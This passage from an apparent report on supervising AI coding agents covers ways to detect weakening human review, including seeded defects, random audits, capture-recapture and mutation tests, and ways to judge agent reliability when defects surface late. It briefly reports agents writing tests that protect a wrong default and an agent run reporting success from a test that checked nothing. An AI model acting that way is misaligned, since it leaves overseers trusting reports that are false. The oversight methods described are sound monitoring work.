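Carlini put most of his effort into tests instead of reading the code. For Linux, he used GCC, an established compiler, as a reference. His test program compiled most of the files with GCC and the rest with the agents' compiler. If Linux then failed to run, the agents' compiler had miscompiled at least one of its files, and the agents could narrow down which by swapping files between the two compilers. Few projects have a trusted reference like this; a company that writes its own billing system, for example, has no second one to compare it with.

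Even with these tests, new features began to break old ones frequently near the end. Carlini added automatic checks to block such changes, and assigned one agent to merge duplicate code and another to improve the design. He still couldn't get Opus 4.6 to fix several of the compiler's limitations, partly because its repairs kept breaking other things. According to Willison's *The Claude C Compiler*, Chris Lattner, who created the compiler framework LLVM, later read the code and compared it to a "competent textbook implementation". So an expert found the code respectable at about the point where the agents could no longer improve it reliably.

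### Will better agents repair it later?

One could argue that the debt doesn't matter because newer agents will clean it up, and a fair amount of evidence supports this. In SWE-CI, newer models always beat older ones from the same company. When agents in Pan and colleagues' experiment succeeded on both versions of a project, they used only about 3% more tokens (the units of text that determine what a model costs to run) on their own code, so agent-written code wasn't noticeably more expensive to work on. In *Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?*, models repaired most defects once they had a description.

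This argument is strong when applied to poor structure. Any agent that looks can see duplicated functions and overgrown files, and OpenAI's clean-up agents already deal with some of them.

It is weaker for latent defects, where the hard part is noticing that anything is wrong. The agents in Pan and colleagues' experiment left almost every inherited failure in place when they had another task to do. A team could instead assign agents to search for old mistakes, as Anthropic did when its Mythos model found thousands of vulnerabilities in existing software. That works best where an agent can recognise a mistake from the code alone, which it can't do with the £5 default because the code doesn't show whether the shop wanted it.

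Searching could still greatly reduce the backlog. In the earlier model of a team that stops reviewing, a twelfth of the latent defects surface each month and the backlog settles at 1,200. If agents found and fixed another twelfth each month, the backlog would settle at 600. But if the team also used the agents to write twice as much code, with the same number of defects per change, the backlog would settle at 1,200 again.

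A team could also throw the old code away and have agents rewrite it. If agents can write a 100,000-line compiler for $20,000, a full rewrite may cost less than years of repairs. But a rewrite preserves only the behaviour that someone has described or tested. In CodeThread's first step, agents did a small rewrite of this kind, and an AI judge considered only about one in seven of their versions equivalent to the original or different only in style. Many of the other differences were harmless, but some were silent defaults like the shop's. A rewrite can therefore remove old latent defects and add new ones, while the tests pass both before and after.

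Some harm also happens before any repair. A later agent can correct the shop's price lookup in minutes, but by then the shop will have taken money for orders it can't deliver, and other code may depend on the £5.

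## How can weakening oversight be noticed before a failure?

A team can notice weakening oversight before defects surface by testing it. The most direct tests are to plant known mistakes and count how many the reviewers catch, or to have experts examine a random sample of merged changes. Measurements that tools already record, such as comment rates and review times, take almost no effort to collect, but they also change when the code improves or the queue gets longer. Most of the direct tests come from other fields, so it isn't clear how well they would work on agent-written code.

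### Signals that tools already record

A leading indicator is a measurement that changes before failures occur. Any team that uses pull requests can calculate several candidates from its records, such as review time per line, comments per thousand lines, and the share of changes approved without comment.

The choice of denominator can hide a decline in oversight. At the business-software company that He and colleagues studied, approvals without a comment stayed at around half of all PRs, so tracking that figure would have given no warning. But people were reviewing fewer PRs, and among those they did review, the share approved without a comment rose from about 56% to 69%.

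Comment rates are an ambiguous sign of weakening oversight. They fall when reviewers read less carefully, but also when agents write better code. More comments don't necessarily make the code safer. In the experiment that Yang and colleagues cite, AI-written reviews added only minor findings. Reviewers can also write trivial comments if managers reward commenting.

Yu and colleagues suggest flagging long runs of approvals by the same reviewer so that someone else can check those changes. The run length that should trigger a flag depends on how often the reviewer normally approves. Someone who approves 40% of PRs has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of approving any given ten in a row, so such a run deserves attention. For someone who rightly approves 90% of PRs, the chance is 35%.

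### Why a slow review may be a quick read

The time between a PR's opening and its approval includes both reading and waiting, so it can increase even when reviewers spend less time reading. Suppose a reviewer has four hours a day for reviews and receives ten PRs a day, which allows 24 minutes for each. Agents then double the number of PRs to 20, and the reviewer cuts the reading time to 15 minutes. That is enough for 16 PRs a day, so the queue grows by four a day. After 20 working days, 80 PRs are waiting and a new one will wait five days.

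Something like this may explain why reviews took longer in Yu and colleagues' data while comments became rarer. Meta seems to have the same problem. The newsletter Engineering Enablement, which comes from a company that sells developer analytics, reports in *what are code reviews even for* that changes per developer at Meta rose by 51% in a year and lines per human-submitted change rose by 106%. The share of changes reviewed within 24 hours is falling, and some large groups have thousands of changes waiting for review.

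A better measure would count only the time people spend looking at the code. Meta (2022) adopted one, called "Eyeball Time", because it was trying to speed up reviews and worried that people would start approving changes without reading them. Dividing the number of changed lines by this time gives a rough reading speed, and a reviewer who gets through 900 lines in two minutes can't have read them closely. A slow speed is weaker evidence of care, because a change can sit open on the screen while the reviewer does something else.

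Even spending longer on code may not mean inspecting it more closely. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) tracked the eyes of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed four short Python files. People had written all the code, but the researchers labelled some passages as AI-generated. Participants looked at the labelled passages for up to 60% longer, but the length of their eye movements, the study's measure of thoroughness, didn't change.

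The files contained planted faults, but Khojah and colleagues didn't record whether participants found them, so it's unclear whether the extra time helped. They cite an earlier study in which looking at faulty code for longer was associated with finding more bugs. Reading time is therefore probably worth recording, mainly to spot reviews that are too short for the reviewer to have properly read the code.

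### Do comments weaken before approvals rise?

If reviewers' comments became vaguer before they started approving more PRs, a program that analyses comments could give an early warning. *Beyond Lexical Metrics*, from September 2026, tested this idea on 10,104 comments that people had left on lines of agent-written code, and found mostly evidence against it.

The researchers measured how varied each comment's vocabulary was, how predictable its words were, how often it mentioned specific code, and whether it requested an action or asked a question. None of the four measures declined steadily as reviewers gained experience. The median comment was only 11 words long, which makes such measures unreliable, but the result was the same when the researchers used only longer comments.

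They then divided the reviews into 50 steps of reviewer experience and used Granger tests, which check whether past values of one series help predict another. Changes in the approval rate helped predict how specific later comments would be. In the reverse direction, only one of four tests was significant, and a result that weak could easily arise by chance among the 48 tests they ran. A team that watched approvals would probably notice a change sooner than one that waited for comments to get worse.

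The researchers had more success with a language model that converts each comment into numbers representing its meaning. Reviewers' later comments differed from their earlier ones more than randomly split groups of the same comments differed from each other. The paper recommends monitoring reviewers with this measure, but that seems premature, because comments also change when a reviewer moves to another part of a project, and a change doesn't necessarily mean the comments got worse.

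A program trained on this signal classified sets of five consecutive comments as coming from the earlier or later half of a reviewer's record. Its F1 score was 0.74, barely better than the 0.71 from answering "later" every time, and it misclassified about six in ten of the earlier sets. Even a perfect version would detect only that a reviewer had gained experience, not that they had become careless.

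### Planting defects to see who finds them

A seeded defect is a mistake that a team inserts to test whether a check finds it. Because the team knows how many it inserted, it can calculate the share that reviewers catch.

If reviewers catch 12 of 20 seeded defects, the estimated catch rate is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 39% to 78%. That range is too wide to show a gradual decline. The team needs about 97 seeded defects in each of the two periods it compares to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 60% to 40%, and nearly 390 in each to have the same chance of detecting a fall to 50%. If it already knows its normal catch rate precisely, about 48 in the new period are enough to detect a fall to 40%.

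At its October 2026 merge rate, Bashi AI would have to seed about one change in 18 to reach 97 seeds a quarter. A team that merges only 150 changes a quarter would have to seed most of them, so it would do better to combine results over a longer period.

A sudden collapse in review is much easier to detect. If reviewers normally catch 60% of seeds, they will miss five in a row only about 1% of the time, so five straight misses could show within days that nobody is reading the code. In the backlog model, by contrast, visible failures rose only from 40 to about 42 in the first month after review stopped.

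Seeds must pass the project's automated checks, or the exercise will measure those checks instead of the reviewers. They should also resemble mistakes that agents make. Reviewers may learn to look for quick edits, such as changing `>=` to `>`. Defects that escaped from the same project are probably better models, if the team puts them into new code that reviewers won't recognise.

*Fixed or Deleted?* (2026) tested whether coding agents repair planted defects, and its design is also useful for testing people. Its author worked in separate copies of ten open-source projects, planted defects in 25 PRs and left five correct. Some defects were visible in the code alone, such as a renamed function that other code still called by its old name. Others broke a rule specific to the project. Before opening each PR, the author wrote a check for the defect and confirmed that it found the defect in the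 proposed version but not in the original.

A working team can use the same kind of check to keep seeds away from customers. Its merge system should keep a list, hidden from reviewers, of seeded revisions, refuse to merge any of them, and reveal each seed as soon as the reviewer has decided. Someone then restores the original code, and the reviewer approves that version separately. Agents shouldn't start other work from the seeded version, because they might copy the mistake.

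Reviewers should know that some changes contain seeded defects, but not which ones. In 2021 Linux maintainers banned contributions from the University of Minnesota after researchers there submitted deliberately flawed patches to test reviewers without their knowledge.

A team also needs to count false alarms, because a reviewer who objects to every change will catch every seed. *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* describes how signal detection theory handles this problem in airport security. One common measure is

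d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z converts a percentage into a position on the normal distribution. Suppose reviewers' hit rate rises from 60% to 75%, but they also reject 25% of sound changes instead of 10%. Their d′ falls from 1.53 to 1.35, so they have become more suspicious but slightly worse at telling good code from bad. The false-alarm rate is harder to measure for code than for luggage, because a change that the team believes is sound may contain a real defect.

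### Fake threats in airport security

Airports have used seeding for years. In threat image projection, the X-ray machine adds a stored image of a weapon or bomb to the picture of a passenger's bag, and the software records whether the screener notices. At many airports, European Union rules require screeners who miss too many of these images to take more training and pass a test before they resume work.

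In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) had 51 screeners rate 600 of these images from one airport. The average hit rate there was 88%, but the screeners considered 34% of the images unrealistic. Some showed an object in an impossible position, such as passing through the heel of a shoe, and others showed a weapon where no attacker would hide it. Unrealistic images were much more common with loose items in a tray (65%) than with bags (8%).

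Unrealistic images are generally easier to spot, so Riz à Porta and colleagues think the hit rate probably overstates how many real threats screeners would find. They still consider it useful for comparing screeners, because those who do well on projected images also do better in certification tests. A software team could likewise trust a change in the catch rate for seeds more than its exact level.

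Projected images are also meant to improve screening. People miss more targets when targets are rare, and the added images make threats seem more common and give screeners regular feedback. If seeding has the same effect on code reviewers, it will make them more careful. That is a benefit, but the measured catch rate may then be higher than it would be if the seeding stopped.

GAO's *Aviation Security* (2016), a report by the US Congress's audit office, describes how such a programme can fail. In one year, nearly 14% of airports sent no results to the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs US airport screening. Software problems on new X-ray machines left the projection system switched off for long periods, and some older machines couldn't upload their results. The agency had no process for checking whether every airport had reported. A software team could have the same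 problem if an update disabled its seeding script and nobody noticed that the results had stopped.

The TSA also ran covert tests in which people carried prohibited items through checkpoints. When a contractor repeated these tests at 40 airports, screeners did worse than they had when local staff ran them. TSA officials suspected that the local tests hadn't stayed secret, and staff at seven of the ten airports that GAO contacted had trouble finding testers the screeners wouldn't recognise. In a small software team, reviewers may likewise recognise a colleague's seeded defects from their style or timing, so someone outside the team should prepare at least some of them.

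When nearly everyone finds an image, the TSA may replace it with a harder one. This keeps the test challenging, but it can lower the hit rate even when screeners are no worse than before. A team that wants to follow a trend should keep its seeds about equally difficult from one period to the next.

### Auditing merged changes at random

Seeded defects show how well reviewers find the mistakes someone thought to plant. To learn about the mistakes agents make, a team can choose merged changes at random and have an experienced developer spend an hour or two on each, running the code and comparing it with the original request. Auditors who instead pick changes that look interesting can't estimate how common defects are. It also helps if the auditors don't know who approved the change.

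If auditors find defects in 8 of 100 changes, the 95% interval runs from about 4% to 15%. If they find none in 60 changes, the team can be 95% confident that auditors would find defects in fewer than 5% of all its changes. Lowering that limit to 1% would take about 300 audits that find no defects.

Trends take more work to measure. To have an 80% chance of noticing a rise from 5% to 10%, the team would need about 435 audits in each period. At two hours per audit, each period would take 870 hours, or most of a quarter for two full-time developers. Few teams could justify this for ordinary code.

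Auditing risky changes more often makes better use of the time, as long as the team corrects for it. At Bashi AI, 71 of 263 changes had only an approval that an agent had submitted. Suppose auditors took 50 of those and 50 of the other 192, and found defects in ten and two, respectively. The raw total of 12 in 100 would overstate the problem, because the sample contains too many of the riskier changes. Weighting each rate by the number of changes in its group gives

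(71 × 20% + 192 × 4%) / 263 = 8.3%

Auditors miss defects too, so these estimates are minimums. If the auditors catch 60% of seeded defects and real defects are about as hard to find, a measured rate of 8% means the true rate is probably about 13%. But an auditor may share the reviewers' misunderstanding of what the program should do, and seeded defects are unlikely to reveal that.

### Estimating the defects nobody found

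Capture-recapture is a way to estimate how many defects remain after two people have searched the same code. Ecologists developed it to count animals. They catch some fish, mark and release them, and then check how many fish in a second catch are marked. Software researchers have used the method on code inspections since the 1990s.

Suppose one reviewer finds 20 defects and another finds 15, of which 10 are the same. The second reviewer found half of the first reviewer's 20 defects. If that reviewer also finds half of all the defects, the 15 must be half of a total of 30. In general, if the reviewers find n₁ and n₂ defects with m in common, the estimated total is

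N = n₁n₂ / m = (20 × 15) / 10 = 30

Together they have found 25 different defects, so about five remain unseen. Because these numbers are small, the standard 95% interval is wide, running from zero to about 11 unseen defects.

The method assumes that the reviewers' misses are independent. Suppose the code also contains 20 defects that neither reviewer can recognise, because neither knows about a rule on refunds. The true total is then 50, but the reviewers' results don't change, so the estimate stays at 30. The team would believe that five defects remained when there were 25.

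| | Findable defects | Defects neither can recognise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the code | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Found by the first reviewer | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Found by the second reviewer | 15 | 0 | 15 |
| Found by both | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Estimated from the results | | | 30 |

Even a partial overlap in which defects reviewers find hard to spot makes the estimate too low. This is a serious problem for pairs of AI reviewers, which often miss the same defects. Two runs of the same model might produce nearly identical lists of defects, which would suggest that almost none remained. A person and an AI system are probably a better pair, although some defects will be hard for both.

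The estimate can also be too high. If one reviewer looks for security flaws and the other for calculation errors, they will find few of the same defects, and an overlap of three instead of ten would give an estimate of 100. Failing to recognize that two comments describe the same defect also raises the estimate. Missing two of the ten matches would raise it from 30 to about 38.

For a fair test, neither reviewer should see the other's comments, which ordinary review tools display to everyone. A typical PR also contains too few defects for a useful estimate, so a team would have to combine results from many changes. The simplest arrangement is to give some of the randomly audited changes to two auditors. If they find few of the same defects, each is probably missing a lot. But a large overlap is much weaker evidence that they have found nearly everything.

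### Would the tests notice a mistake?

When people read less code, tests have to catch more of the mistakes. Reviewers may already rely more on tests. Khojah and colleagues cite a study in which people looked less at the code and more at the tests when they believed a machine had written a change. But agents often write the tests too, and maintainers are more likely to leave test changes unreviewed than bug fixes.

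Mutation testing measures how good the tests are. A tool makes a small change to the code, such as replacing a plus with a minus, and runs the tests. The altered version, called a mutant, is detected if any test fails and survives if they all pass. The mutation score is the share of mutants that the tests detect.

Suppose a shop offers free delivery on orders of £50 or more, and its tests check an order of £30 and another of £80. A mutation testing tool changes `basket >= 50` to `basket > 50`, and both tests still pass because the change only affects orders of exactly £50. This undetected change, called a surviving mutant, shows the team that it needs a test for a £50 order. A conventional coverage report would mark the line as covered because both tests run it.

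The main drawback is computing time. If a full test run takes two minutes, 1,000 mutants need about 33 hours on one machine. Teams can reduce this by mutating only the lines in a new PR and running only the tests that reach them. Some mutants also behave like the original program, so no test can detect them, and someone may have to identify them by hand.

Code can get a high mutation score and still be wrong. Suppose an agent writes the silent £5 delivery price for Norway and then a test that expects £5. If a mutant changes the price to £6, the test fails and the score improves, even though the test is protecting the defect. A rising score is therefore weak evidence that anyone has checked what the tests expect, though a fall on new code is still a useful warning that the tests are getting weaker.

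### Can anyone still explain the code?

A team can also lose its understanding of the code while its tests and reviews seem fine. In *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (2026), practitioners describe developers who can't explain code they have merged, and knowledge that only one person holds. The paper recommends using code review to check understanding, and notes that this works only if reviewers ask about the reasoning behind a change as well as its behaviour.

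In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026) tested understanding more directly. Each of 35 students, academics and professional developers wrote one short Java method by hand and produced another with an AI chat assistant. The researchers then put four mistakes into each method and asked the participants, who hadn't expected this, to find them. They also gave each participant an unfamiliar method with five mistakes.

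| Code | Mistakes found | Average time per mistake found |
|---|---|---|
| Written by hand | 88.5% | 37 seconds |
| Written with AI help | 80.0% | 60 seconds |
| Unfamiliar | 66.9% | 109 seconds |

The maintainers of a change that an agent wrote and nobody read are probably most like the participants with unfamiliar code. The gap could be much larger in a real project, because the study used single methods and participants had a description of what each should do. Asking people how well they understand their code would have missed much of the difference. Higher ratings did go with finding mistakes faster, but 18 of the 33 participants whose ratings the researchers analysed gave the same rating to both methods they had produced.

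In *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026), 54 computer science students built a simple web game, some with an agent that edited the code and others with a chatbot that gave only short, generic examples. The agent users produced more accurate games but scored much lower on questions about their own code. When both groups then had to extend their games without the agent, the agent users did only slightly better, despite starting from better code.

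Among the agent users, those who accepted changes file by file answered more questions correctly than those who accepted them automatically (78% against 62%). The groups had only seven and six people, and the file-by-file group also knew more about web programming beforehand, so the way they accepted changes may not have caused the difference. According to *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), no study has traced which practices prevent this loss of understanding outside the classroom.

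Questions about code take little effort to produce. For *VibeJam* (2026), from the same group as the web game study, an AI model wrote 27 questions about websites that participants had built with agents, and a manual check found no factual errors in them. Participants scored 87.5% on what their website did but only 62.5% on which functions its code contained, where guessing would give 50%. Remembering function names isn't very important, though, and a team would learn more by asking what the program does when a payment fails halfway through.

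A repair exercise is more realistic. Once a month, a team could choose a component at random, plant a defect in a copy of it, and give a developer half a day to find and fix the defect without an agent. If the developer can't, someone else can try. If nobody can, that is a clear warning that oversight has weakened, even if the component has never failed.

These exercises are too slow to run often enough to measure a trend. If developers complete eight of ten repairs, the 95% interval for the success rate is about 49% to 94%. Developers could also fail because they are out of practice at working without agents, not because they don't understand the component. Including an older component that the team knows well would help separate these explanations.

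Developers still need to be able to work without agents when the agents can't find the cause of a failure, or when the program does exactly what someone asked for and the request was wrong. For routine repairs, it is reasonable to object that exercises without agents are artificial because developers will always have agents. A team could let people use agents in some of the exercises and test whether they can tell a correct repair from a plausible wrong one.

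### Choosing between the methods

| Method | What it measures | Main cost | How it misleads | Use on AI-written code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comments and approvals | Visible reviewer activity | A short script | Better code can look like less care | Tried in public projects and a company |
| Review time | Reading and often waiting | A script or screen tracking | Queues can look like care | Tried in the same settings |
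| Seeded defects | Share of known mistakes caught | Preparing and removing seeds | Seeds may be too easy | *Fixed or Deleted?* tested agents; the test for people comes from airports |
| Random audits | Defects in merged changes | Hours of expert time per change | Auditors miss defects too | Borrowed from quality control |
| Capture-recapture | Defects that two reviewers both missed | A second independent review | Shared blind spots make the total too low | Borrowed from ecology |
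| Mutation testing | Whether tests detect small changes | Computing time | Tests can protect wrong behaviour | Borrowed from conventional testing |
| Questions and repairs | Whether people understand the code | Staff time | People may just be out of practice | Questions tried in short experiments |

A team the size of Bashi AI couldn't run all of these at full scale, but it might manage a smaller programme. Each quarter, it could prepare 48 seeds at half an hour each, audit 60 changes at two hours each, and run four half-day repair exercises. This would take about 160 hours, or just under a third of one developer's time. Once the team knew its normal catch rate, it would have a good chance of noticing a fall from 60% to 40%. If the audits found nothing, the team could be fairly sure that auditing every change would reveal defects in fewer than one in 20. With more than 1,700 merges a quarter,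 that could still mean dozens of defective changes, and the team would have little chance of finding a serious defect that occurs once in 1,000 changes.

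## How should an agent's reliability be judged when defects surface late?

If defects in a coding agent's work take months to surface, a clean record is weak evidence that its code is sound. Suppose 1,000 merged changes show no defects after a month. If defects take a year to surface on average, a team can be confident only that fewer than about 3.75% of the changes are defective, compared with 0.3% if every defect surfaced immediately. Waiting gives a better answer, but companies often replace a model before most of its defects have appeared. Test results and maintainers' opinions arrive much sooner, but there is little evidence of how well they predict later defects. Random audits are a better alternative to waiting because auditors look for defects directly.

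### How much does a clean month prove?

Doctors face a similar problem when estimating the risk of complications they haven't yet seen. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, reminded surgeons that reporting no deaths in their operations didn't mean the risk was zero. They recommended a formula often called the rule of three. If an event hasn't happened in n cases, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is about 3/n.

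To apply this to code, suppose each of n changes has a probability p of containing a defect. The chance that none does is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper limit is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For small p, the natural logarithm of 1 − p is about −p, and the logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so p is about 3/n. For 1,000 changes, the limit is 0.3%.

This calculation assumes that someone would have noticed every defect by now. If people notice only a fraction F of defects within the observation period, the chance that a change contains a defect that they notice is pF. The chance of a clean record is then (1 − pF)ⁿ, and the limit becomes

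p ≈ 3/(nF)

With a constant hazard and a mean latency of m, F is 1 − e^(−t/m) after time t. For one month and a mean of 12 months, F is about 0.08, which gives

3/(1,000 × 0.08) = 3.75%

Watching 1,000 changes for a month therefore provides as much evidence as watching 80 changes until all their defects surface. The table shows the limit for 1,000 clean changes after longer periods, including for a mean latency of four years, roughly what researchers have found for vulnerabilities.

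| Time since each change merged | Limit if mean latency is 12 months | Limit if mean latency is 4 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 3.75% | 14.5% |
| 3 months | 1.4% | 5.0% |
| 12 months | 0.5% | 1.4% |
| 24 months | 0.3% | 0.8% |

If the changes have different ages, a team can add up F for each change and use the sum in place of nF. For example, 1,000 changes merged steadily over the past year would count as about 368. The same correction applies if some defects have already surfaced. Two known defects among 1,000 month-old changes suggest a true rate of about 2/80, or 2.5%, with an upper limit of about 7.9%.

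The formula treats the changes as independent and equally likely to be defective. If an agent copies one mistake into 50 changes, those changes are not independent and should count as little more than one. The formula also works only if people trace each defect to the change that introduced it.

The hardest part is choosing F, which depends on the product as well as the agent. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that the same software can seem much more reliable to one user than to another. They cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running time. With 5,000 copies in constant use, such a fault would show up about once a year, but in an internal tool on a single server it would probably never appear. An agent that writes internal tools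 could therefore have a much cleaner record than one that works on a popular app, even if both make the same mistakes.

### A limit is not an estimate

The 3.75% limit is the highest defect rate that fits the evidence reasonably well, and the true rate could be far lower. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that treating the limit as an estimate can lead to bad decisions. Suppose a second agent has merged only 100 changes, also with no defects after a month. Its limit is 37.5%, but only because it has merged fewer changes. A team that rejected the second agent for its higher limit would have no evidence that it was worse.

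The paper recommends starting from what people already know and updating it. Littlewood and Strigini show a convenient way to do this for failure rates, which also works here. Suppose a team's experience with similar agents is equivalent to seeing two defects in 100 fully observed changes, a rate of 2%. The new agent then makes 1,000 changes in a month with no defects found, but because defects surface late, these count as only 80 fully observed changes. The estimate falls to 2/180, or 1.1%. If the team ignored the delay and counted all 1,000 changes, its estimate would be 2/1,100, or 0.2%.

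### When can anyone call a change clean?

Researchers face this question when they train programs to predict which code changes will cause defects. These programs learn from past changes labelled defective or clean, but the correct label may not be known for years. This delay is called verification latency.

*Class Imbalance Evolution and Verification Latency in Just-in-Time Software Defect Prediction*, by Cabral, Minku and colleagues, examined ten open-source projects and measured the time from a defective change to the repair that revealed it. This ranged from one day to 4,210 days, or about eleven and a half years. The median was 15 days in Brackets, a code editor, but 416.5 days in Spring Integration, which connects business applications.

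Cabral and colleagues count a change as clean if nobody has linked a defect to it after 90 days, and they relabel it if someone finds a defect later. In most of the projects, the median delay in finding a defect was close to 90 days or below it, so up to about half of the known defective changes would first have counted as clean. They accept this rather than wait longer because projects change over time, and old examples can become misleading by the time their labels are reliable. Teams that judge agents have the same problem, and it is worse for them because the agents change too.

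Their data also provide a check on the example's assumption of a constant hazard. With a constant hazard, three-quarters of the defects take 4.8 times as long to surface as the first quarter. In these projects, they took at least nine times as long. In Camel, another tool for connecting applications, a quarter of the known defects surfaced within two days, but the slowest quarter took more than 266 days.

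For ordinary bugs, the example may therefore be too pessimistic about the first month. About half of Camel's known defects surfaced within 29 days, and an F of 0.5 lowers the limit for 1,000 clean changes from 3.75% to 0.6%. In Spring Integration, only a quarter of the known defects surfaced within 75 days, so F at one month is below 0.25 and the limit is above 1.2%. These values of F are too high because the data omit undiscovered defects. The data also contain SZZ's usual errors.

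A clean month in a project like Camel would be good evidence that an agent makes few mistakes that surface quickly, but very little evidence about mistakes that surface slowly. A team should therefore calculate separate limits for ordinary bugs and security flaws. F may also be lower for an agent than for the people whose past defects were used to estimate it. In the experiment by Patel, Liao and colleagues, agents were worse at avoiding defects that silently gave a wrong result than defects that caused an error message.

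### Can heavy testing replace waiting?

If its reliability goal is modest, a team can avoid the wait by squeezing years of use into a few days of testing. This becomes impractical for very high reliability. If failures occur at a constant rate, a program must run for the equivalent of three years without failing before a team can be 95% confident of less than one failure a year. Littlewood and Strigini describe the same limit by saying that if all anyone knows about a program is that it has run for a certain time without failing, there is only an even chance that it will run that long again without failing.

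NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a flight system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Testers running a single copy would wait about 1.1 million years on average to see one failure, or 114 years if they ran 10,000 copies at once. One failure would still be too few to estimate the failure rate precisely.

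Engineers can also fix the bugs they find in testing and extrapolate the improvement. In one program that Butler and Finelli examined, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% to less than 0.1% over six bug fixes. If that trend continued, the program would meet the flight target after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini found similar diminishing returns in a command and control system. Between its 40th and 130th failures, total testing time grew nearly twelvefold, but the average time between failures grew less than fourfold.

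Butler and Finelli identify one exception, a system that receives inputs rarely but can process them quickly. If a program receives one input a month and testers can run each input in a tenth of a second, they could test it to the flight standard in about 16 days. But they would also need to know the right answer for every input. Looking back after 20 years, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) wrote in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that cheap computing had made much longer tests possible, so the main doubt was now whether the tests could be trusted to detect a wrong result.

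Most agent-written software doesn't need to be as reliable as a flight computer, but its code changes constantly. At Bashi AI's pace of about 19 merges a day, no version of the product would run unchanged for a week. Each change could introduce a new fault, so a failure-free year provides only partial evidence about the latest version. Littlewood and Strigini cite evidence that fixes to some large systems eventually become as likely to reduce reliability as to improve it.

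They suggest designing the system around the software so that the software doesn't have to be extremely reliable. UK nuclear guidelines at the time didn't let engineers assume that safety software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, so other safety mechanisms had to provide the rest of the protection. A company could similarly limit refunds in a small, separate program that agents can't edit. A latent defect in the main code could then cost the company no more than that limit in refunds, even if nobody could estimate how likely the defect was.

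### Models leave before their defects arrive

Suppose a company uses a model for four months, and the defects the model introduces take a year to surface on average. When the company replaces the model, only about 15% of those defects will have surfaced. A year later, about 69% will have surfaced, but by then the company may have used three more models.

Published research is also delayed. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues studied agents' PRs dating from December 2024 to July 2025, but their paper came out in September 2026. Although the study needed only 30 days of observation, the agents it describes were more than a year old when it appeared.

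Whether the old model's record is a good guide to the new one depends on how similar they are. Littlewood and Strigini make this point about software developed with the same methods, and add that nobody has a convincing measure of similarity. Even if every project is equally likely to succeed, a short history proves little. Starting with no other information, they calculate that after n successes in n attempts, the chance that the next one succeeds is

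(n + 1)/(n + 2)

Five reliable models in a row would give the sixth about an 86% chance of being reliable, and the team can't yet be sure the fifth was reliable.

Ignoring the old model's record would still waste useful evidence. Newer models usually do better on coding tasks, and the project's tests, instructions and review rules may not have changed. A team could give the old evidence half its usual weight. In the earlier calculation, two defects in 100 changes would then count as one in 50. After a clean month, the estimate would fall from 2% to 1/130, or 0.8%, instead of 1.1%. The less a team relies on old evidence, the more the new agent's early lack of reported defects affects its estimate, so allowing for the delay in finding defects becomes even more important.

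### Comparing agents at the same age

Comparing agents by all their known defects favours the newer one, because people have had less time to find its mistakes. Suppose two agents each merged 1,000 changes, 40 of them defective, and defects again take an average of 12 months to surface.

| | Older agent | Newer agent |
|---|---|---|
| Age of the changes | 12 months | 1 month |
| Defective changes | 40 | 40 |
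| Defects found so far | 25 | 3 |
| Defects found in the first month after merging | 3 | 3 |

The newer agent appears eight times as reliable as the older one if we count every defect found so far. Counting only the defects that people found within a month of each change shows that the agents are equally reliable, but it leaves out most of what we know about the older agent.

Takerngsaksiri and colleagues made their comparison fair by following every PR for the same 30 days and dropping those merged too close to the end of the data. This removed 67 of Claude Code's 130 PRs. To avoid wasting data, they also drew Kaplan-Meier curves, a standard method for including right-censored cases (those whose follow-up ends early).

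Bugs in code of the same age don't always have the same chance of being found. If a company starts using AI to look for bugs in October, it may find bugs in September's code within weeks, although similar bugs in January's code stayed hidden for nine months. The agent that wrote September's code would then look less reliable than the agent that wrote January's code when the two are compared at the same code age. Comparing changes from the same months and the same product reduces this problem, and assigning tasks to the agents at random also deals with differences in task difficulty.

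Even a fair comparison can require more changes than a team has. Suppose 4% of one agent's changes are defective and 2% of another's. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, a team would need about 1,800 changes from each agent if it waited a year after each merge for defects to surface, or about 14,700 if it waited only a month.

### When early silence earns trust

Some teams may stop reviewing an agent's code once it has a clean record, such as 200 merged changes with no known defect a month after each merge. An agent whose changes are defective 4% of the time would produce about eight defective changes in that sample. It would have a 53% chance of meeting the standard if defects took an average of 12 months to surface, compared with about 0.03% if they all surfaced immediately.

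Maintainers seem to trust agents more as they get used to them. *Merged, Not Measured* examined 1,262 agent-written changes intended to make software faster. The share that maintainers accepted rose from about a third to 70% with the number of PRs they had already merged from the same agent. Acceptance was no higher when the agent had added tests. These maintainers may have learned what the agent did well, and some projects may accept most of what agents send them. But the maintainers' experience consists largely of earlier merges, and some of the defects in those would still have been latent.

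A team's trust in an agent can also make the agent's record look better than it should. If the team responds to a clean record by reading less code, people will notice fewer old defects in passing, and F will fall. If F falls from 0.08 to 0.04, the number of known defects will halve although the agent is no better, and the team may respond by checking even less. After 1,000 clean changes, the correct limit would be 7.5%, but a team that hadn't updated F would still calculate 3.75%. The team could break this cycle by auditing a fixed share of changes at random, however well the agent has done.

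### Tests, merges and maintainers' opinions

For a team that can't wait for defects to surface, the easiest measure is whether the code passes its tests, which rules out many mistakes. But a pass means little if the tests didn't run properly. In *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (2026), an outdated line in a project's instructions led agents to run a test command that tested nothing, and the result was reported as a success. The agents had fixed the bug in nearly every run, but the test result provided no evidence of that.

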